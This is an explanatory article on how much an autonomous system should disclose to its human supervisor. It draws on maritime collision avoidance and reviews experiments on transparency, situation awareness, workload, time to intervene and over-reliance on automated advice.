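# How much an autonomous system should tell its human supervisor, and how this depends on the situation, the oversight and the time to intervene

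## What a supervisor must know before stepping in

When an automated system steers a ship, flies an aircraft or runs a plant, a person often watches, ready to approve, correct or take over. This person may be called an operator, a pilot or a navigator, but the general word is supervisor. How much the system should show the supervisor about its own working is an old design problem without a fixed answer. If it shows too little, the supervisor has to guess whether it is about to do the right thing, but if it shows too much, the supervisor may not have time to read it all.

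Suppose an automatic collision-avoidance system is steering a cargo ship, and another ship is approaching head-on from 6 nautical miles away. The cargo ship begins to turn to starboard (right) without an order from the supervisor, who is on the bridge or in a control room ashore. The turn is probably correct, because the international rules for preventing collisions require two powered ships meeting head-on to each turn to starboard. But the system may have turned for another reason, such as a false radar echo, or it may have missed a fishing boat on the new course. The supervisor must decide whether to let the turn continue.

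The US Air Force's *Autonomous Horizons* (2015) calls this arrangement supervisory control. The system takes in information, decides and acts by itself, while a person can set its goals and intervene as needed. What the person can find out about the turn depends on the system's transparency, meaning how much it shows of what it is doing, why, and what it will do next.

Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir point out in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (2022) that the same word has a nearly opposite use. For someone operating a robot remotely, an interface is transparent when the automation seems to vanish. Short delays and good feedback make the operator feel they are handling the remote objects directly. That would be the wrong aim on the ship, where the supervisor needs to see into the automation to judge it.

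Seeing into the system should improve the supervisor's situation awareness. The human-factors researcher Mica Endsley divided this into three levels in 1995: perceiving what is there, understanding what it means, and foreseeing what comes next. On the ship, the supervisor at level 1 sees the other vessel and the changing heading. At level 2, the supervisor understands that the two ships were on a collision course and that the turn is meant to end it. At level 3, the supervisor foresees where both ships will be in ten minutes.

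Showing a supervisor more information may increase mental workload, which is how much of a person's limited attention and working memory a task takes up, because there is more to read on the screen. But it may also reduce workload, according to van de Merwe and colleagues, because a supervisor who can see the predicted passing distance does not have to work it out and hold it in memory. Which effect is larger depends partly on how well the designer has arranged the display.

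Some of what a supervisor needs to know belongs in training rather than on the display. Drawing on Endsley, van de Merwe's *Teaming with automation in future maritime systems* (2023) distinguishes understanding the system in general (its logic, reliability, capabilities and limits) from understanding how it is performing in the current situation. A navigator can learn in training that radar sometimes misses small wooden boats. The screen cannot mark a boat that the radar has missed, but if it marks every object the system has detected, a navigator who looks out of the window can notice that a boat is missing from the screen.

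### The automation conundrum

As a system becomes more autonomous, reliable and robust, the people overseeing it have lower situation awareness and are less likely to be able to take over manually when needed. Endsley called this the automation conundrum in *From Here to Autonomy* (2017). A supervisor who has watched five hundred good turns has little reason to check the next one closely, and has had no practice doing the job alone.

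Engineers describe such a person as out of the loop. According to the US Air Force document, people in this position are slow to detect that something has gone wrong and then slow to work out what it is. The document gives several causes. Interfaces often leave out needed information and give little feedback. People are bad at monitoring, and their vigilance can decline after as little as 30 minutes. Someone who is watching also takes in information passively instead of using it to steer.

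Transparency acts directly on only one of these causes, the missing information. A richer display does not stop a supervisor's attention from drifting, though it may help them catch up faster when they look back. Van de Merwe and colleagues, who reviewed 17 relevant experiments, raise the hope of a "free lunch", in which transparency relieves part of the conundrum without losing any of the benefits of automation. Endsley was less hopeful about the conundrum as a whole. In a summary of her paper, *On the road to autonomy, remember the operator* (2016), she concluded that it will undermine performance and safety in many applications as long as success depends on human oversight and intervention.

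### Two ways to sort the information

A designer who wants to show the supervisor more must first know what information the system could show. Researchers mostly use two schemes to identify it.

The older one, the four-stage model, comes from *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000). It divides a system's work into acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying the decision out, to help designers decide which functions to automate and to what extent. Van de Merwe applied the model to displays, reasoning that if a system works in these four stages, the display could show what each stage produces. For a ship, these products are the objects detected, the picture of the risk, the planned action and the action under way. A designer can group the items from one stage into a transparency layer, which the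 display shows or hides as a whole, as van de Merwe has done for collision avoidance at sea.

The other scheme starts from the person's understanding. In *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014) built the SAT model on Endsley's three levels. The model is for soldiers who work with robots and uncrewed vehicles, and "agent" means the automated system. Level 1 covers the system's current state, goals and proposed actions. Level 2 adds its reasoning and the constraints it considered. Level 3 covers its projections: the expected outcome, the chance of success or failure, and the uncertainty of these predictions.

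The table sorts the same ship's turn by both schemes. Each ship is travelling at 15 knots, and the system has chosen a 30-degree turn.

| Item on the display | Four-stage model | SAT model |
|---|---|---|
| A ship dead ahead, 6 nautical miles off, making 15 knots | Acquiring information | Level 2, as a constraint on the plan |
| The two ships will meet in 12 minutes if neither turns | Analysing information | Level 2, as the reason for the turn |
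| A turn to port and a cut in speed, both rejected | Selecting a decision | Level 2, as alternatives weighed |
| A 30-degree turn to starboard, chosen | Selecting a decision | Level 1, as the proposed action |
| Rudder over, 10 degrees of the turn completed | Carrying out the decision | Level 1, as the current state |
| The ships will pass about 1.5 nautical miles apart, if the other holds its course | No stage of its own | Level 3, as the projected outcome |

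The four-stage model has a clear place for what the sensors have detected, which matters when the worry is a missed fishing boat. It has no separate place for the predicted result of the turn. Navigators care a great deal about that result and measure it by the closest point of approach, the smallest distance two craft will reach if both keep to their predicted paths. The SAT model has a separate level for predictions, but detected objects fit it less neatly, and another designer could reasonably put some of the rows at different levels. Van de Merwe and colleagues cite an earlier review, which found that studies using the SAT model disagreed about which information belonged to which level.

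Both schemes are better used to organize information than to explain how supervisors think. In a reply to Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning share his concern that models of automation derived from human information processing may not describe what operators do in complex systems.

The distance of 1.5 nautical miles in the last row of the table is highly uncertain because it assumes that the other ship keeps straight on. If its navigator wrongly turned 30 degrees to port, both ships would be heading for the same side and would stay on a collision course. A system can model shallows and weather, but it generally cannot know what a person at the helm of another ship will do in a complex situation, as Rødseth, Wennersberg and Nordahl argue in *Towards approval of autonomous ship systems by their operational envelope* (2021). Giving the supervisor only the 1.5-mile figure would therefore be falsely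 reassuring.

Chen and colleagues found the literature divided on how best to display such uncertainty, though they lean towards ranges and graphics over numerical probabilities. In one of their examples, a rise in the chance of success from 0.95 to 0.99 looks slight, but the same change expressed as odds, from 19:1 to 99:1, looks like a fivefold gain.

### Approving, intervening, monitoring

What the supervisor needs from the display also depends on the oversight level, meaning what the supervisor does about the system's actions. Van de Merwe and colleagues sorted the experiments in their review by oversight level. In some, people responded to the system's proposals. In others, the system acted by itself while people supervised it and took over when necessary. In the rest, people only monitored the system.

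Suppose the ship's system must have approval for each manoeuvre. It displays the planned turn and waits. The supervisor has to decide whether the turn is the best option, and knowing the rejected alternatives is as useful for this as knowing the chosen one. If the supervisor does nothing, the ship holds its course towards the other vessel.

Under supervisory control in the strict sense, the system may act unless someone stops it, so doing nothing instead lets the turn go ahead. The supervisor has to judge whether something is wrong and whether they could do better from this point. Early signs of the system's intention, or any sign that the ship is departing from its plan, are more useful here than a full comparison of options.

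A person who only monitors has no control over the turn. For example, an officer ashore might follow the ship on a screen while a colleague holds the controls. The officer then needs to know only what the ship is doing and what that means for their own task. This information can still be useful, for instance as a reason to warn the colleague, but van de Merwe lists the lack of any means of control among the factors that limit what transparency can achieve.

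A ship may move from one level to another during a voyage. Rødseth and colleagues give the example of a bridge that is empty at night in good weather and fully crewed during port operations. A display designed for a single level would work poorly for part of the voyage.

### Whether there is time

However good the information is, the supervisor has to take it in before the chance to act has gone. The time to intervene runs from the first sign that action may be needed to the last moment at which it would still help. A simple inequality, offered as an illustration and not as an established law, expresses the demand:

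time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to act ≤ time to intervene

Two ships approaching head-on at 15 knots each close the gap at 30 knots, or half a nautical mile a minute. From 6 nautical miles apart, they meet in 12 minutes. The supervisor has less time than that to intervene, because ships respond slowly to the rudder. If a turn helps only when it starts at least 2 minutes before the ships would meet, and the first sign of trouble appears at 6 miles, the supervisor has 10 minutes. If noticing takes 30 seconds, understanding 90, deciding 60 and acting 20, the total is 3 minutes and 20 seconds, which leaves time to study every row of the table and call the other ship by radio.

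If the system instead waits until the ships are 2 miles apart and then turns the wrong way, the first sign of trouble comes later. The ships will meet in 4 minutes, only 2 of them usable, and the same supervisor with the same display is too late. If the system had displayed its plan at 6 miles, before it moved the rudder, the supervisor would have had 8 more minutes. Disclosure can therefore add to the time available to intervene as well as use it up.

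A warning that comes 25 seconds before a collision leaves the supervisor little time to spare. Someone who takes 3 seconds to notice it, 8 to understand it, 4 to decide and 3 to act has used 18 seconds, and the craft needs part of the remaining 7 to respond. Even an accurate, well-written explanation would make the response too late to prevent the collision if it took 10 seconds to read, because the total would rise to 28.

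Rødseth and colleagues proposed a similar condition for the approval of autonomous ships. For safe operation, the response deadline must be longer than the operator's maximum response time. The deadline is the minimum time for which the automation can keep the ship safe, and the maximum response time is the longest a person needs to reach the controls, gain situation awareness and be ready to act. They give rough response times of 1 minute for a crew member who is awake but busy with something else, and 20 minutes for a crew that is asleep. Fjortoft and Rødseth (2020), in *Using the operational envelope to make autonomous ships safer*, apply the same requirement to the interface, which must leave the human enough time to understand the situation and do the right thing.

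Their condition works where the system can calculate its own deadline and raise an alarm early enough. A system that is turning towards a fishing boat it has not detected raises no alarm, so the supervisor has to notice the problem unaided. Noticing is then likely to be the slowest step, and it takes even longer if one person is watching several ships. Porathe (2023), in *Alarm and hand-over concepts for human remote operators of autonomous ships*, considers this arrangement likely on long ocean crossings. The next step, understanding the situation, takes longer when the situation is more complex, meaning that more objects and constraints bear on the decision. Five ships and a sandbank, for example, take much longer to understand than one ship ahead.

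A fast decision does not help if it is wrong, and Chen and colleagues list several ways a supervisor can be wrong. Stopping a correct turn is disuse of the automation. Letting a wrong turn run is misuse, here called over-reliance, which means accepting what the system does or proposes without adequate checking. A supervisor can also spot a wrong turn but replace it with another bad manoeuvre. Good transparency should make all of these errors rarer. It need not increase people's trust in the system, and Chen and colleagues say plainly that information exposing an unreliable system should lower that trust.

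The detail that prevents these errors also takes time. The US Air Force document makes this point about decision aids, which are systems that recommend a course of action. People combine the recommendation with what they already know rather than simply obeying it. This gives them one more thing to consider, so the decision can take longer. Bad advice also makes mistakes more likely.

As an invented example, suppose that a supervisor with a bare display takes 60 seconds to understand a turn and misjudges 10 turns in 100. Adding the reasons to the screen raises the time to 105 seconds but reduces the errors to 4 in 100. In the 10-minute case, the extra 45 seconds are worthwhile because they prevent more than half of the errors and still leave minutes to intervene. With 2 minutes or less, the better judgement comes too late to be useful.

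Chen and colleagues suggest that a supervisor under time pressure may need only the proposed action and its projected outcome (levels 1 and 3), because their levels are separate kinds of information rather than steps to be followed in order. On the ship, the system could report "Turning 30 degrees to starboard, will pass at 1.5 miles," which anyone can read in a few seconds. But the system calculated that distance from the objects it had detected, so the message would look just as reassuring if it had missed the fishing boat.

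## Laboratory and control-room experiments that added information step by step

Chen and colleagues advise showing only the proposed action and its outcome when time is short. This advice depends on knowing what each kind of information contributes. Researchers have tried to measure this by building several versions of one display and comparing how well people work with each. Each version adds something to the previous one, such as the system's reasons.

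In many of these experiments, the system proposes an action and the participant accepts or rejects it. A single overall score can mislead because, if the system is right in 8 cases out of 10, a participant who accepts every proposal without checking scores 80 percent but catches no errors. Researchers therefore count correct acceptances (agreeing to a right proposal) separately from correct rejections (turning down a wrong one). The correct rejections show whether the participant is useful as a safeguard.

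### Two plans for defending a base

In 2016, Mercado and colleagues published an experiment in which participants defended a base with uncrewed land, sea and air vehicles. For each mission, a software agent proposed two plans, based on the vehicles' speed, coverage and capabilities, and recommended one. In each block of eight missions, the agent recommended the wrong plan three times, so a participant who always followed it would have been right five times.

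The display had three levels of transparency, each adding one level of the SAT model. The first showed the plans, the second added the reasons for them, and the third added the projections.

Van de Merwe and colleagues report that correct acceptances and correct rejections both rose with transparency. A similar later experiment had the same result. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) lists Mercado's experiment among those in which people used the automation more accurately without taking longer or reporting a higher workload, and among those in which ratings of trust and usability rose.

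This is close to the "free lunch" that van de Merwe and colleagues hoped for. But an agent that is wrong in three missions out of eight gives people a strong reason to check it, and a system that unreliable should never be used on a ship's bridge.

### A convoy and its detours

Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Agent Reasoning Transparency*, focused on wrong acceptances, which they treated as a sign of over-reliance. In their first experiment, 60 people with an average age of 21 each supervised a simulated convoy of their own crewed vehicle, an uncrewed ground vehicle and an uncrewed aircraft. An agent called RoboLeader proposed detours around possible hazards on the planned route, such as dense fog or heavy traffic.

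RoboLeader made 18 proposals over three missions of about half an hour each, and 6 of them were wrong. Participants could catch the wrong ones by reading messages from their commander, who sometimes reported that a hazard had cleared. They also had to watch camera feeds for threats and answer questions about the situation, so they could not give RoboLeader their full attention.

The researchers divided the participants into three groups of 20. The first group saw only the proposed detour, the second also saw the reason for it, and the third saw both of these and the age of the underlying information, for instance one, four or six hours. The table gives the average for each group.

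| Measure | Proposal only | With the reason | With the reason and its age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong proposals accepted, out of 6 | 3.25 | 1.14 | 2.65 |
| Right proposals rejected, out of 12 | 0.85 | 1.10 | 0.75 |
| Correct decisions, out of 18 | 14.10 | 15.70 | 14.70 |
| Trust in the agent, from 12 to 84 | 58.55 | 54.40 | 61.60 |

Participants who were given no reason for the proposals accepted slightly more than half of the wrong ones. Of the eight people in the experiment who accepted all six wrong proposals, six were in this group. Giving the reason cut wrong acceptances by about two thirds and did not make people reject significantly more of the right proposals. The overall gain in correct decisions fell just short of statistical significance.

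The group given the reason also gave the lowest trust scores, but the difference was statistically significant only in comparison with the group that saw the information's age. Lower trust was appropriate because RoboLeader was wrong a third of the time.

Adding the age of the information undid most of the improvement. Wright and colleagues attribute this to ambiguity. Someone who learns that a report of fog is six hours old cannot tell from its age alone whether the fog is still there. The experiment also made it easy for participants in doubt to accept the detour. They knew nothing about conditions on it, but the researchers had told them that it was at least as safe as the original route.

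Wright and colleagues also suggest that the extra information began to overwhelm people, but their measurements give this explanation little support. Neither workload ratings nor eye-tracking data differed significantly between the groups, although only 12 people in each group had complete eye-tracking data. Lack of time cannot explain the result either, because participants had 15 seconds to acknowledge a proposal, which all of them managed, and the simulation then paused until they had decided.

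In a second experiment, the map also showed possible hazards on the detour. Access to RoboLeader's reasons now had little effect on over-reliance, and differences between individuals mattered more, possibly because participants who could compare the two routes themselves had less need of the reasons. Showing participants the age of the information still seemed to do harm, as they performed worse and decided faster when they had it.

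### Checking a recommendation against a map

Monica Tatasciore and Shayne Loft, at the University of Western Australia, and their colleagues have run a series of experiments using one task. A participant chooses which of two uncrewed vehicles to send on a mission, based on how soon each would arrive, how easily others could discover it and how much fuel it would use. The importance of these factors changes from mission to mission, and conditions along a vehicle's path, such as rain, can raise or lower its scores on them. A decision aid called the Recommender proposes one vehicle, and the participant accepts it or chooses the other.

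The sparse version of the display shows how much weight the Recommender gave to each factor. The full version also shows which vehicle it rated better on each factor, with bar charts of how it calculated the scores. Each chart has a symbol for every condition used in the calculation. If the Recommender leaves out rain on a vehicle's path, the rain symbol appears on the map but not on the chart, so a participant can catch the error by comparing the two.

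Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025) pooled six of their group's experiments in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*. With the full version, people were better at telling good advice from bad, made correct decisions faster, and reported lower workload and higher trust. The gain came from accepting good advice more often. People did not reliably get better at rejecting bad advice, and they became more inclined to agree with the Recommender.

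It may seem odd that people could become better at judging advice without catching more of the errors. The explanation lies in how the researchers measured judgement. They used signal detection theory, which separates a person's ability to tell two things apart from a general leaning towards one answer. If H is the share of right proposals that a person accepts and F is the share of wrong proposals that the person accepts, then:

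sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

bias: c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a share into a distance from the middle of a normal curve, so 50 percent becomes 0 and 90 percent becomes about 1.28. A higher d′ means better discrimination, and a negative c means a tendency to agree.

In a made-up example, a person using the sparse display accepts 80 percent of the right proposals and 20 percent of the wrong ones, which gives a sensitivity of 1.68 and a bias of 0. With the full display, the same person accepts 90 percent of the right proposals and still accepts 20 percent of the wrong ones, so sensitivity rises to 2.12 and bias moves to −0.22. The person now discriminates better and agrees more readily, but still catches 80 percent of the wrong proposals.

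The real differences can be small. In one of two experiments that Tatasciore and colleagues reported in 2025, 73 students worked with a Recommender that was right 80 percent of the time. They accepted 92 percent of its correct advice with the full display and 88 percent with the sparse one, a difference of between one and two recommendations out of 40. Correct rejections and overall sensitivity did not differ significantly between the displays, but the students' tendency to agree with the Recommender did.

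The other experiment, with 88 students, suggests that people need practice to benefit from a fuller display. In the first block of 50 missions, students with the full display did no better than those with the sparse one. By the third and last block, the full-display group was faster and better at telling good advice from bad. Many laboratory studies are short and use beginners, so they may underestimate what a trained supervisor could do with the same display.

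### Whether reasons encourage over-reliance

Reasons can make a bad proposal look well founded. A supervisor who sees a detailed chart may assume the system has done its work properly and so check less. The growing bias towards agreement in the pooled experiments fits this objection, and some other results fit it better. According to *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, Bhaskara and colleagues found in 2021 that greater transparency led to fewer correct rejections and poorer discrimination.

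The data do not support a general rule that more information makes people miss more errors. Correct rejections rose in Mercado's experiment, and in Wright's first experiment, giving people the reason alone prevented most of the wrong acceptances. In the pooled results, correct rejections did not change reliably.

System reliability may account for part of the disagreement. Mercado's agent was wrong in 3 missions out of 8 and RoboLeader in a third of its proposals, whereas the Recommender was wrong in a quarter or a fifth of missions in the most recent experiments. These tasks differ in many other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive. However, in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2023), Gegoff and colleagues varied reliability within a single experiment and told participants beforehand how reliable the system was. Transparency helped participants reject wrong advice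 when they knew that reliability was low, but not when they knew it was high. The researchers suspected that participants did not examine the information closely when they expected the advice to be right.

This is the automation conundrum on a small scale: the charts could be complete and correct and still go unread.

Raising the stakes can give people a reason to look. In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes*, participants could check the decision aid's advice with a calculator, but had to pay a financial penalty to use it. When more money depended on a decision, they checked more often and were more likely to reject wrong advice. When the aid was more transparent, they checked less often and their decisions were no more accurate. They may have checked less because they could see the system's calculation and had less need of a calculator, so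 the drop is not necessarily over-reliance. The effect of stakes is not well established, because the same type of incentive made no difference to accuracy in Tatasciore and colleagues' experiment with 73 students.

Another approach is to show the supervisor how confident the system is. The 2024 experiment tested this with 131 students, about half of whom saw a label marking the Recommender as "somewhat" or "highly" confident in its advice. All the students used both the sparse and the full display. The full display improved their accuracy, but the confidence labels had no overall effect. When the label was "somewhat", students rejected more of the wrong advice, but also more of the right advice, and took longer to decide. The labels changed how suspicious students were without helping them see which advice was wrong.

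### Less time and other work to do

In the pooled experiments, participants reached correct decisions faster with the full display, probably because the charts reduced the mental arithmetic they had to do. Showing more information can shorten the time to understand when it saves people this kind of work.

Tatasciore and Loft, in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, gave people either 25 or 12 seconds to decide. With 12 seconds, people used the Recommender's advice less accurately and reported a higher workload. Greater transparency improved accuracy, but it did not reduce the negative effects of the shorter time.

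These two findings are easy to confuse, but an invented example shows the difference. Suppose that people with a sparse display get 80 percent of their decisions right when they have 25 seconds and 70 percent when they have 12. With a fuller display, they get 85 and 75 percent right. The fuller display improves accuracy even when time is short, but having less time still lowers accuracy by 10 percentage points with either display. Tatasciore and Loft describe this kind of result. If the fuller display had protected people from time pressure, their accuracy would have fallen by less than it did with the sparse display.

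A designer therefore cannot use a better display to justify a later warning. The experiment never gave participants less than 12 seconds, and they knew the task was coming. It does not show whether the benefit would remain at 5 seconds, or for someone who was looking elsewhere when the warning came.

A competing task seems to have a similar effect. Tatasciore and colleagues reviewed earlier experiments and report that transparency did not offset the accuracy people lost when they had to do a second, unautomated task at the same time. A supervisor of several ships would face both problems.

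A changing situation may be harder still. *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*, published in 2023, used a simulated naval radar screen on which participants had to gather evidence over time to spot ships behaving in a suspicious pattern, instead of judging one finished proposal. Automation that directed their attention helped, but making it more transparent did not improve their performance.

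### Nuclear operators and a plant-wide agent

Most of this evidence comes from students approving proposals, but Skraaning and Jamieson ran three experiments with licensed control-room operators in a simulator of a whole nuclear power plant. The experiments, reported in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (2019), tested the principle that people should be able to observe directly what automation is responsible for, what it can do and what it is doing.

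In the first two experiments, the automation controlled individual components while the operators ran the plant and dealt with faults. The more transparent interface showed automatic activity next to the component concerned, and operators could open detailed displays of the controllers and programs. They also received spoken and visual reports about what the automation was doing.

According to van de Merwe and colleagues' summary, the operators responded faster to minor and major faults, noticed more departures from normal operation and were more successful at completing tasks such as a start-up sequence. They also found the work less complex, and the researchers used this perceived complexity as a measure of mental workload.

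Situation awareness improved only in the second experiment. In the first, the automation reported what equipment had failed but not why. In the second, some operators heard both, and they rated their own awareness higher than operators who heard only what had failed or nothing at all. On the ship, the equivalent would be telling the supervisor "Radar contact lost because of heavy rain" rather than just "Radar contact lost".

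The third experiment had a different outcome. This time a single agent started up the whole plant from cold, while the operators monitored it and stepped in when it was interrupted. Some operators had to infer what the agent was doing from the ordinary plant readings. Others had two additional displays showing the agent's current step, what it had done, what it would do next and any alerts.

The additional displays did not improve situation awareness, reduce workload or help operators achieve their goals. Operators who had them noticed fewer departures from normal operation and checked the system less often. These losses are serious in a control room, because a large part of the job is noticing when something has begun to go wrong.

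Van de Merwe and colleagues offer two related explanations. Operators may not have had the capacity to watch both the plant and the agent, and the separate displays may have drawn their attention away from the plant. In the earlier experiments, someone looking at a pump could also see what the automation was doing to it. A ship's navigator could face the same problem if they had to look away from the radar picture to read about the system's plan on another screen.

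The operators' role had also changed. When the automation handled single components, they still ran the rest of the plant and could use the new information immediately in their own work. The plant-wide agent left them less to do, so knowing its current step may have helped them less. The third experiment also measured situation awareness by a different method, which makes that result harder to compare with the others.

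The second and third experiments differed in the size of the agent, the position of the information, the operators' role and the method of measurement, so the results cannot show which difference removed the benefit. Researchers could test the position of the information by repeating the third experiment with the plant-wide agent's information built into the ordinary plant displays. If the benefit returned, the separate screens would be the likely cause.

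### Results at each oversight level

The review by van de Merwe and colleagues covers studies published from 2000 to the start of 2021. They searched three databases, found 1,575 different papers and kept 17 that compared degrees of transparency in safety-critical work. About half were military. Sorting the studies by oversight level shows a clearer pattern than pooling them.

| Oversight level | Studies | Situation awareness | Mental workload | Performance |
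|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approving proposals | 6 | Only one study measured it, with conflicting results | No change | Often better at accepting right proposals and rejecting wrong ones |
| Supervising and intervening | 5 | Better or unchanged | Usually lower, but higher in one study | Mostly better, except with the plant-wide agent |
| Monitoring only | 6 | Better in one study, otherwise no clear effect | Mixed | Only one study measured it and found no effect |

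Transparency lengthened response times for people approving proposals in one study, shortened them in two, and made no difference in another. In the study of supervisors whose workload rose, participants had to guide a robot back whenever it left its track. They gave higher ratings mainly for physical demand, although the display had added only text. The researchers thought participants might have counted the extra reading as physical effort.

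Results for people who only monitor are the weakest, partly because there is little to measure when a person has nothing to do. In *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member* (Boyce, Chen and colleagues, 2015), for example, 45 students watched a simulated robot vehicle that accompanied a squad of soldiers. One group saw the vehicle's current status, another also saw which parts of the terrain would help or hinder it, and a third saw its projected status and the uncertainty as well.

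Boyce and colleagues expected situation awareness and workload to rise with each addition of information, but they found no significant differences in either. The experiment divided 45 people among three groups, so it could easily have missed a modest effect.

The review's evidence is weaker than its table may suggest. Twelve of the 17 studies used people who were not experts in the work, often students. Only four used experts or experienced users (nuclear operators in one, airline pilots in another and car drivers in two). Sample sizes ranged from 10 to 176, and some studies reported so few statistics that van de Merwe and colleagues could not combine the results into an average effect.

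The studies also measured the same ideas in different ways. One tested situation awareness with two methods and found an improvement with only one. The other method asked participants to rate their own awareness, and van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that such ratings may reflect people's confidence in their awareness more than the awareness itself. The nuclear operators rated themselves by the same method, so there is some doubt about their improvement too.

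Later work has made the evidence on approving proposals more precise but hasn't settled what happens at the other oversight levels. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* cites a 2023 paper by Sargent and colleagues, along with the 2022 review, for the conclusion that transparency can improve accuracy without taking more time or adding to workload. The six experiments that Tatasciore and colleagues pooled in 2025 allow better estimates, but they all used the same or a very similar vehicle task, so they cannot show how a trained supervisor would perform when a system acts by itself and gives no sign that anything is wrong.

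All 17 studies in the review are limited because they compared less information with more, usually by adding items to those already on the screen. If people do better when a display shows the action, the reasons and the projected outcome, the improvement could come from the outcome alone or from all three together. To test Chen and colleagues' advice for supervisors in a hurry, an experiment would have to show the action and the outcome without the reasons.

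## Ship collision avoidance: working out what the navigator must be shown

The laboratory experiments compared displays that researchers had already designed. Anyone designing a display for a real job must first work out what its user might need to know about the system. Koen van de Merwe and his colleagues have done this in detail for collision avoidance at sea. They started with what navigators do on the bridge today and ended with a radar screen that can show an automatic system's workings at three levels of detail.

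### The rules that ships follow

Ships follow the International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea (COLREGs), which came into force in 1977. When two powered ships are at risk of colliding, the rules usually require one, the give-way ship, to keep clear, and the other, the stand-on ship, to hold its course and speed so that the give-way ship can predict where it will be.

Each ship's duty depends on how the two meet. In a crossing, the ship that has the other on its starboard side gives way. An overtaking ship keeps clear of the one it is passing. When two ships meet head-on, both turn to starboard. Some craft also have priority because of what they are doing. For example, a powered ship must generally keep clear of a boat that is fishing, whichever side the boat is on.

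The duty to stand on has a limit. If the give-way ship does nothing, the stand-on ship may act, and it must act once the other ship can no longer prevent the collision alone.

Standing on is awkward to supervise because a ship that is correctly holding its course looks the same as one whose system has failed to detect the danger. A supervisor can tell them apart only if the display shows that the system has detected the other ship and has chosen to hold course.

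To judge whether a risk exists, navigators rely heavily on the closest point of approach, which a modern radar calculates for each ship it tracks. Let r be the other ship's position relative to one's own, and v its velocity relative to one's own. Then:

time to closest approach: t = −(r · v) / |v|²

distance at closest approach: d = |r + v t|

In the earlier example of two ships meeting head-on from 6 nautical miles apart, a 30-degree turn by one of them raises d from zero to about 1.5 nautical miles. A 12-degree turn raises it to only about 0.6, or to about 1.25 if the ship turns when they are still 12 miles apart.

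Whether 0.6 nautical miles is enough is largely up to the navigator's judgement, because the COLREGs use words such as "early", "substantial" and "safe" without defining them numerically, as *Safe Vessel Operations* points out. Conventional practice can also differ widely from the legal reading of the rules. Navigators have to consider both, since they need to follow convention to avoid a collision and the law to avoid prosecution if something goes wrong.

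Somebody must define "safe" as a number, such as a minimum passing distance, before an automatic system can use it. A supervisor who does not know that number may think the system is faulty when it is following its settings. For example, if the limit is half a mile, a 12-degree turn at 6 miles satisfies it but looks like an error to a supervisor who would never pass another ship closer than a mile.

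### From avoiding collisions to judging a system that avoids them

On most ships today, the navigator combines the view from the window with the radar, an electronic chart and the Automatic Identification System (AIS), through which ships broadcast their identity, position, course and speed. They then decide whether there is a risk of collision, which rule applies and what to do. When a system takes over these steps, the navigator still needs their own picture of the traffic, but must also know what picture the system is using, because a difference between the two may be the first sign of trouble.

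*A state-of-the-art review of AI decision transparency for autonomous shipping* says that AI decisions must be transparent and that alternative decisions must be easy to carry out.

Sharma (2019) had already identified the information navigators need for situation awareness, and *Collision avoidance on maritime autonomous surface ships* (2019) had examined the tasks of operators ashore and how they could fail. Van de Merwe and his colleagues wanted to know what the system should disclose about how it works.

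They used a goal-directed task analysis, which starts from a person's goals, identifies the decisions each goal requires, and lists the information needed for each decision. According to van de Merwe's doctoral thesis, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, the team observed and interviewed 11 navigators at work and drew on the COLREGs, procedures, case studies and traffic situations. The team first described how navigators avoid collisions themselves, then worked out how the task changes when they supervise an autonomous system instead, and checked the analysis in workshops with experts.

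For example, a navigator at the controls who wants to pass a crossing ship safely must decide whether to give way. The navigator needs to know which side the other ship is on, how close it will come and what kind of vessel it is. A supervisor with the same goal must decide whether the system has correctly worked out that it has to give way. The supervisor needs the same information, plus the system's own version of it and the duty the system has derived.

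The team then sorted the items by the four-stage model, which they adapted to ships using a guideline from DNV, where van de Merwe is a researcher. DNV is a Norwegian classification society, which sets technical standards for ships and checks whether they comply. Its guideline, DNV-CG-0264, calls the stages condition detection, condition analysis, action planning and action control.

| Stage in DNV's terms | What the system could show | What the supervisor can check |
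|---|---|---|
| Condition detection | Every ship and object it has detected, their types, the status of its sensors | Has it found everything? |
| Condition analysis | The ships that pose a risk, the type of encounter, the room to manoeuvre | Has it understood the situation and applied the right rule? |
| Action planning | Its duty under the rules, the planned track, the next course and speed | Will the plan work? |
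| Action control | The current course and speed | Is the ship doing what the system planned? |

Designers can draw the boundaries between the stages differently. A report by DNV GL (now DNV) treats action planning and control as a single part of navigation.

DNV wrote the guideline to help decide whether an autonomous or remotely operated ship is acceptable. According to DNV's *AROS class notation*, the first version dates from 2018, and DNV has since revised it, drawing on projects with companies that develop these ships. The 2021 edition, *Autonomous and remotely operated ships*, sets out principles for assessing them and a process for approving new designs. If the country where a ship is registered agrees, DNV can use the guideline to verify independently that the ship is at least as safe as a conventional one.

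The guideline is also the basis for a family of certificates described in Ocean News's *DNV Launches Autonomous and Remotely Operated Ships Class Notations*. The certificates differ by mode of operation (remote control, decision support, supervised autonomy or full autonomy) and by whether the people in control are on board, ashore or both. These categories matter because a display has to suit the level of oversight.

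### Why the decision comes first

The task analysis identifies what information a supervisor could need, but not how much of it to show or when. In *Operationalising Automation Transparency for Maritime Collision Avoidance* (2023), van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues expect that showing everything at once would overload the supervisor, while showing items in isolation might not give the full picture of the system's reasoning.

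The four-stage model does not determine what to show first either, because it puts the stages in order without ranking them by importance. A display could follow that order and begin with the detected objects, but Van de Merwe and colleagues chose to begin with the decision and work backwards. They reasoned that a supervisor first wants to know whether the system can avoid the collision, which the planned manoeuvre shows most directly. A supervisor who finds the plan puzzling can then check the analysis behind it and, if necessary, the sensor data behind the analysis.

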